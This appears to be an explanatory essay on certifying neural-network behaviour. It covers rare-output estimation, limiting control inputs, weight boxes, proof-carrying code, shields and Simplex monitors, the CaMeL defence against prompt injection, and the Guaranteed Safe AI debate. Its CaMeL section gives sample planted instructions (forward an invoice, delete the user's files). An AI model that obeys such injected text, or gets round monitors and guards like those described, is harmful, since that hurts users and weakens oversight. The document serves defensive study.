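Access to the weights may help most when failures are so rare that sampling would never find one. Wu and Hilton (2024) tested this at the Alignment Research Center in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They estimated the probability that transformers with one, two and four layers would give a particular token the highest score. The inputs came from eight distributions, such as random hexadecimal strings and random English words. In each distribution, the tokens were independent.

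To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution. They then picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so ordinary sampling would almost always find no cases of a target token and couldn't show which targets were more likely than others.

Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution where the rare output is more common and corrects for the change. Suppose the output occurs exactly when the first token is "zebra", a token with probability one in a million. If we choose "zebra" half the time instead, about half our samples will produce the output. We count each of these as 0.000001/0.5 = 0.000002 of a case, so the average over all samples is about one in a million, the correct probability.

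Both methods use gradients to look for a useful distribution. The gradients measure how much each possible token change would raise the target's score, and computing them requires the weights. The simpler method adjusts the probabilities at each position separately. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs with high scores, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter only together.

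The other two methods extrapolate from the model's internal values and don't need an example of the rare output. The better one records the vector just before the output layer for each of a set of ordinary inputs and splits each vector into two uncorrelated parts. It then treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, so a thousand inputs give a million artificial vectors. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. The other method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

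Both importance sampling methods were more accurate than the recombination method, which was more accurate than the bell curve method. The bell curve method was barely better than always guessing the same number, which is roughly what ordinary sampling does here. The simpler importance sampling method did better on smaller models and the random walk method did better on larger ones, though results varied considerably between distributions.

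Estimates that used the model's internals beat ordinary testing, but none of them is a certificate. Importance sampling is correct on average, but it will probably return zero if its search never finds an input that causes the output, and the search is likely to miss a well-hidden trigger. The recombination method doesn't need to find such an input, but it can be badly wrong if the two parts it recombines depend on each other. Wu and Hilton also adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known probabilities of other tokens, which an auditor wouldn't normally have.

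Wu and Hilton still think that extrapolation is worth pursuing. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambling function whose output looks random. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen 256-bit output, so importance sampling fails, but treating the output as random gives the right estimate of its probability, one in 2^256. The Alignment Research Center later pursued the same goal with a method for networks with random weights.

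Wu and Hilton's experiments covered only single-token outputs, where the model always picked the highest-scoring token. As with ordinary sampling, an estimate applies in deployment only if the inputs come from the stated distribution. They suggest relaxing this requirement by choosing a distribution wide enough to give every possible deployment input some probability. If an auditor could then prove that the failure rate was lower than the probability of the least likely input, no input could fail. For ten-token prompts drawn evenly from a vocabulary of 50,000, that would mean proving a failure rate below about one in 10^47, whereas the rarest outputs in these experiments had a probability of one in 10^9.

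## Limiting the control input so that a certificate is possible

Nobody can yet prove a useful claim about all 10^47 ten-token prompts, but a designer can often restrict a network to far fewer control inputs, or limit what those inputs can change. The certificate then covers a narrower claim, and the system needs a mechanism to keep that claim true in use.

### A short list of allowed settings

The two-unit network keeps y between 0 and 5 when c lies between 0 and 1, but fails at c = −0.01 and c = 1.01. If its users need only the functions at c = 0 and c = 1, the designer can add a few lines of ordinary code that accept only "mode 0" or "mode 1" and set c to exactly 0 or 1 before the network runs. The auditor then only has to verify two functions, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), neither of which exceeds 5. The failure at c = −1 no longer matters, because the network never receives that value. The certificate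 now depends on the code as well as the weights, but the code is short enough to check by reading.

A list of modes also allows a stronger specification, because the auditor can state exactly what the output should be in each mode. This is impossible for a control input whose meaning nobody has defined.

The number of modes to check grows quickly when switches combine. Twenty independent on/off switches give 2^20 = 1,048,576 modes, and at one minute per proof a single computer would need about two years. If the designer allows at most two switches to be on at once, there are 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 modes, which take three and a half hours. If each switch affects only its own part of the network and of the specification, 40 checks are enough, two per switch. A verifier can also treat the switches as uncertain inputs, so that one bound may cover many modes.

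Some hypernetworks already have a fixed set of control inputs. In *HINT*, Krukowski, Bielawska and colleagues (2024) trained one on a series of image-recognition tasks. Each task has its own embedding, a short list of numbers that the hypernetwork turns into the weights of a classifier. If the system accepts only the stored embeddings, then for ten tasks there are ten ordinary networks to verify. But if the system isn't told which task an image belongs to, it has to choose the embedding itself, and the ten certificates wouldn't show that it chooses correctly.

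For a language model, a list of ten fixed instructions helps much less, because the text that the user wants summarised can contain other instructions and so also act as a control input. Such a list makes certification easier only if nothing outside it can switch the network's behaviour.

### Generators with bounded output

When a system needs too many control values to list, the designer can limit the weights that those values produce. The one-weight hypernetwork computed y = θx with θ = 2z − 1. If we clip θ to between 0.2 and 0.8, y has the same sign as x for every z, including untested ones. But the limit removes useful functions along with harmful ones. The system can no longer flip the sign of x, as it did at z = 0, or output zero for every x, as it did at z = 0.5.

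In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) developed a way to choose such limits for a trained network, to help people retrain it without losing what it could already do. Their method gives each weight an interval, and together the intervals form a box of possible weight settings. Interval bound propagation, with the weights as the uncertain quantities, gives a lower bound on accuracy on examples of the original task that holds for every network in the box. The method searches for a large box that keeps this bound above a chosen threshold. After any later training step, the developer moves each weight that has left its interval back to the nearest end.

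The guarantee holds whatever data or training method produced the new weights, so the same argument would cover weights from a hypernetwork if the system clipped them to the box before use.

The loss of capability can be large. In one test, a small network had to learn new handwritten digits without forgetting earlier ones. With a plain box, its accuracy on the second task averaged 20%. When the researchers used sample data from that task to decide which weights to leave free, the average rose to 73%. In tests on hate speech and multilingual reviews, they retrained only a final linear layer on top of a fixed language model, and performance on the new tasks dropped little. Interval bounds loosen with depth, so in a deep network the method may have to keep the early layers' weights almost fixed.

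The certificate also covers only average accuracy on a sample, so it can't rule out a rare trigger. With 10,000 held-out examples, the auditor has to subtract about 1.2 percentage points from the certified accuracy to get a guarantee, at 95% confidence, for average accuracy on new examples from the same source.

Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, proved a stronger result for environments small enough that every dangerous state can be listed. In one, an agent crosses a frozen lake, a 4 × 4 grid with holes in the ice. The network gives each of four moves a probability, and the agent takes the most probable. Suppose three moves are safe and one leads into a hole. If the safe moves have a total probability above 3/4, at least one of them has a probability above 1/4, and the dangerous move has a probability below 1/4. The agent therefore takes a safe move. They found a box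 of weights in which a condition of this kind holds at every dangerous position, then retrained the agent on a second map while clipping its weights to the box.

| Method of retraining | Dangerous positions on the first map where it still chose safely | Safe runs on the first map |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 88% | 10% |
| Penalty for changing important weights | 94% | 60% |
| Clipping to the certified box | 100% | 100% |

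All three methods learned the second map perfectly. In tests on larger maps, clipping slightly reduced performance on the new task at 8 × 8. The theorem guarantees safe moves on the first map, but it does not guarantee that the box contains a policy that reaches the goal on either map.

Choosing an interval for every weight is awkward in a large network, so Krukowski and colleagues put the intervals on the embeddings. Their program passes an interval embedding through the hypernetwork to get a range for every generated weight, then passes those ranges through the classifier. For a given image, this bounds the classifier's output for every control input in the interval. Training on later tasks can still change the weights the hypernetwork generates for earlier ones, because only a penalty limits such changes. An auditor should therefore recompute the bounds after training finishes.

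Fast weights need a limit on their total size because small updates accumulate. Shrinking the old matrix before each update, as RetNet does, provides this limit if the updates are bounded.

The type of limit matters too. In the earlier two-dimensional example, ten copies of the input (1, 1) produced the output (10, 20), and the slow weights guaranteed that the second number was twice the first. Clipping every entry of the matrix to between −2 and 2 gives the output (2, 2), which is small enough but breaks that guarantee. Scaling down the whole matrix gives (1, 2), which preserves the guarantee, but one copy of (1, 1) gives the same result, so the output no longer reflects how often an input occurred.

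### A certificate for one frozen function

A designer can also leave the generator unrestricted and certify each function it produces. For example, when the hypernetwork generates a classifier for the medical tests a patient has had, the system could freeze the weights, run a verifier, and use the classifier only if the proof succeeds. If the proof fails, the system could use a simpler classifier that has already passed verification. The system doesn't have to certify the other million possible classifiers until someone wants to use them.

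The certificate must identify the function it covers. One way is to record a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that in practice changes whenever the file changes. The hash should cover everything that defines the function, including the architecture, any frozen prompt and the numerical precision. A matching hash shows only that the file is the same one, so the recipient still has to trust whoever claimed to have verified it. Ammann (2026), in *Safeguarded AI*, names this as an open problem for verified AI systems, since people who didn't produce a proof need good reason to believe that it applies to the system they have been given.

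In *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula (1997) solved the corresponding problem for ordinary programs. The recipient publishes a safety policy, which might specify the parts of memory a program may read. The supplier sends the program with a proof that it obeys the policy. The recipient's computer works out from the program itself what the proof must establish, and a small checker confirms that the proof establishes it. The program can then run any number of times without further safety checks. Necula used this method to run packet filters, which select network traffic, inside an operating system. They were ten times faster than equivalent filters written in a standard interpreted language, whose interpreter checked memory access as they ran.

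The recipient doesn't have to trust the supplier or the software that found the proof. If someone alters the program or the proof, either the check fails or the altered program is still safe.

For the two-unit network, a proof of this kind can be a single number. To show that y stays between 0 and 5 for every c from 0 to 1, the supplier sends the weights and the number 0.5. The recipient splits the range of c at 0.5 and applies interval arithmetic to each half, which takes a few additions and multiplications. If someone changes unit A's weight on c from −10 to −11, the check still succeeds, correctly, because y stays in range, but it fails if someone deletes unit B's bias. In a larger network, finding good places to split may take a long search, but the recipient only has to repeat the arithmetic on the final pieces. Because there may be billions of pieces, a proof for a neural network can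 be far too long to send.

Necula doubted that proving properties of finished programs would scale to realistic sizes, and thought it more promising for compilers to produce the proof while translating the program. Similarly, designers could train a hypernetwork to favour weights that a verifier can check.

This approach suits hypernetworks much better than chat models. A hypernetwork may generate a classifier that takes eight numbers as input and processes thousands of patients, so the input is narrow and there is time to verify the classifier before use. With a chat model, freezing the complete context leaves nothing to prove, because one run gives the next token or its probabilities. Freezing only the developer's opening instructions brings back the original problem, because the user can still write anything. Each new message also extends the context, so a certificate for the previous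 context doesn't cover the next reply.

### Guards around an unverified network

A guard on the network's output, such as the filter with a judge program that Melo and colleagues propose, can make a property hold for every control input without analysing the weights. If we replace any output of the two-unit network below 0 with 0 and any output above 5 with 5, the specification holds for every c. But at c = −1 the network computes x + 10, which is never less than 5, so the guarded system outputs 5 for every x, which is useless.

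In reinforcement learning, where a network learns to act by trial and error, researchers call such a guard a shield. It checks each proposed action against a model of the environment and replaces actions that could lead to an unsafe state. Anisimov and colleagues point out that shields can hide a network's loss of safe behaviour, since the system still looks safe as the shield replaces more and more of the network's actions.

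The Simplex architecture, a design from control engineering, adds a complete backup controller. A complex, unverified controller normally runs the machine. A monitor tracks the machine's state and switches control to a simple, verified controller before the machine reaches a state that the simple controller couldn't recover from.

Suppose a neural network drives a car at 20 metres per second towards a wall, and the backup controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, and the network can accelerate at up to 3 metres per second squared. Before the next check, the car could travel just over 2 metres and reach 20.3 metres per second, from which it needs 20.3²/(2 × 5) = 41.2 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore switch to the backup controller if the wall is less than 43.3 metres away. The car then stops in time regardless of the network's outputs,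 weights or prompt.

The proof relies on assumptions about the car instead of the network. It assumes the brakes are strong enough. On a wet road where they slow the car at only 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 51.5 metres to stop and hits the wall. The proof also assumes that the monitor has a reliable measurement of the distance. These assumptions are much easier to establish than the behaviour of a large network, but only because "don't hit the wall" is a simple property of speeds and distances. A guard for a language model's advice would need an equally clear test for bad advice.

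### Separating instructions from data

Software that uses language models to act on someone's behalf is vulnerable to prompt injection. An assistant reads an email or web page for its user, and the text contains an instruction planted by an attacker, such as "forward the latest invoice to this address". The model should treat the attacker's text as data, but it may treat it as a control input.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, enforces the distinction outside the model. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it, a "privileged" language model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a program. A separate "quarantined" model reads the untrusted material but can't use tools. An interpreter runs the plan, records where every value came from, and checks a security policy before each tool call.

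Suppose a user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in some meeting notes and send him a report. The privileged model plans two steps, extracting the address and sending the report, without reading the notes, so an instruction in the notes to delete the user's files can't add another. The notes might still contain a false address for Bob, and the quarantined model might return it. But the interpreter has recorded that the address came from the notes, so a policy can block the report or ask the user to confirm.

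On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks with prompt injection attacks, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks while completing about as many tasks as comparable systems. That result is evidence only about the attacks tested, but CaMeL's design is meant to guarantee that untrusted text can't change the plan and that data goes only where the policy permits. The design doesn't guarantee that an answer is true, since a planted sentence can still cause the quarantined model to write a bad summary. It also treats the user's request as trusted, so it doesn't defend against a user who asks for something harmful that the policies allow.

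Even the guarantee about data has gaps. CaMeL's plans use a restricted form of the programming language Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that some features of Python, such as errors, prevent strong guarantees about where information flows. If a plan stops with an error whenever a salary exceeds £100,000, and otherwise sends a routine email, the missing email reveals that the salary is above £100,000, even though no step sent the salary.

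### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Some researchers want to make proof the basis of AI safety in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines a guaranteed safe system by three components: a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier that supplies a proof or a probability bound. The world model distinguishes this approach from most network verification, which checks claims about outputs, such as "y stays between 0 and 5". A world model is needed for claims such as "no patient receives a dangerous dose", which also depend on pumps, nurses and bodies.

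They start with the limits of testing. Experts evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways round its safety measures within a day of its release. They compare AI with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Under their proposal, nobody needs to understand the network if a verifier can show that a particular output, such as a control plan for a power grid, meets the specification in the world model.

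Dalrymple and colleagues concede that specifications become harder to write as systems become more general. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, someone would have to define harm and model what people do with the advice. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest several alternatives to such specifications, including formulas that use neural networks to recognise concepts such as harm, but the proof is then only as reliable as those networks.

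In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that engineers have known the practical limits of formal verification for decades, and that we should be extremely sceptical of strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal only shifts the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by one of the proposal's authors, calls these the two most substantive published or recorded critiques.

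Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection about world models. They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. That is true, but including uncertainty can make a guarantee too weak to be useful. In their example, a model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, so a proof about n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.1%, this lower bound falls to about 37% after 1,000 steps.

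They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because a dangerous plan has to work only once, in a situation the AI has chosen, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything the AI might do. The critics are therefore right about open-ended assistants for now. Their objection is much weaker for a braking system or a packet filter, where engineers already have good models and exact specifications.

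The largest attempt to build the proposal has moved in that direction. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up its Safeguarded AI programme to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, who then ran the programme, wrote that it had cancelled a plan to fund specialised AI for this work because ordinary frontier models were improving so quickly that they would probably soon have most of the necessary abilities. According to Ammann, its current director, timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely by May 2026. By then the programme had moved £18 million to open-source tools that help AI systems write mathematical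 models, specifications and proofs.

The first applications are in cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading candidate was a formally verified firewall for critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. An AI would write the software along with a proof, and a small trusted program would check the proof, much as in Necula's scheme. The firewall's guarantee would hold regardless of the AI's prompt or weights, because the AI isn't part of the finished firewall. Ammann expects the guarantee to still depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit.
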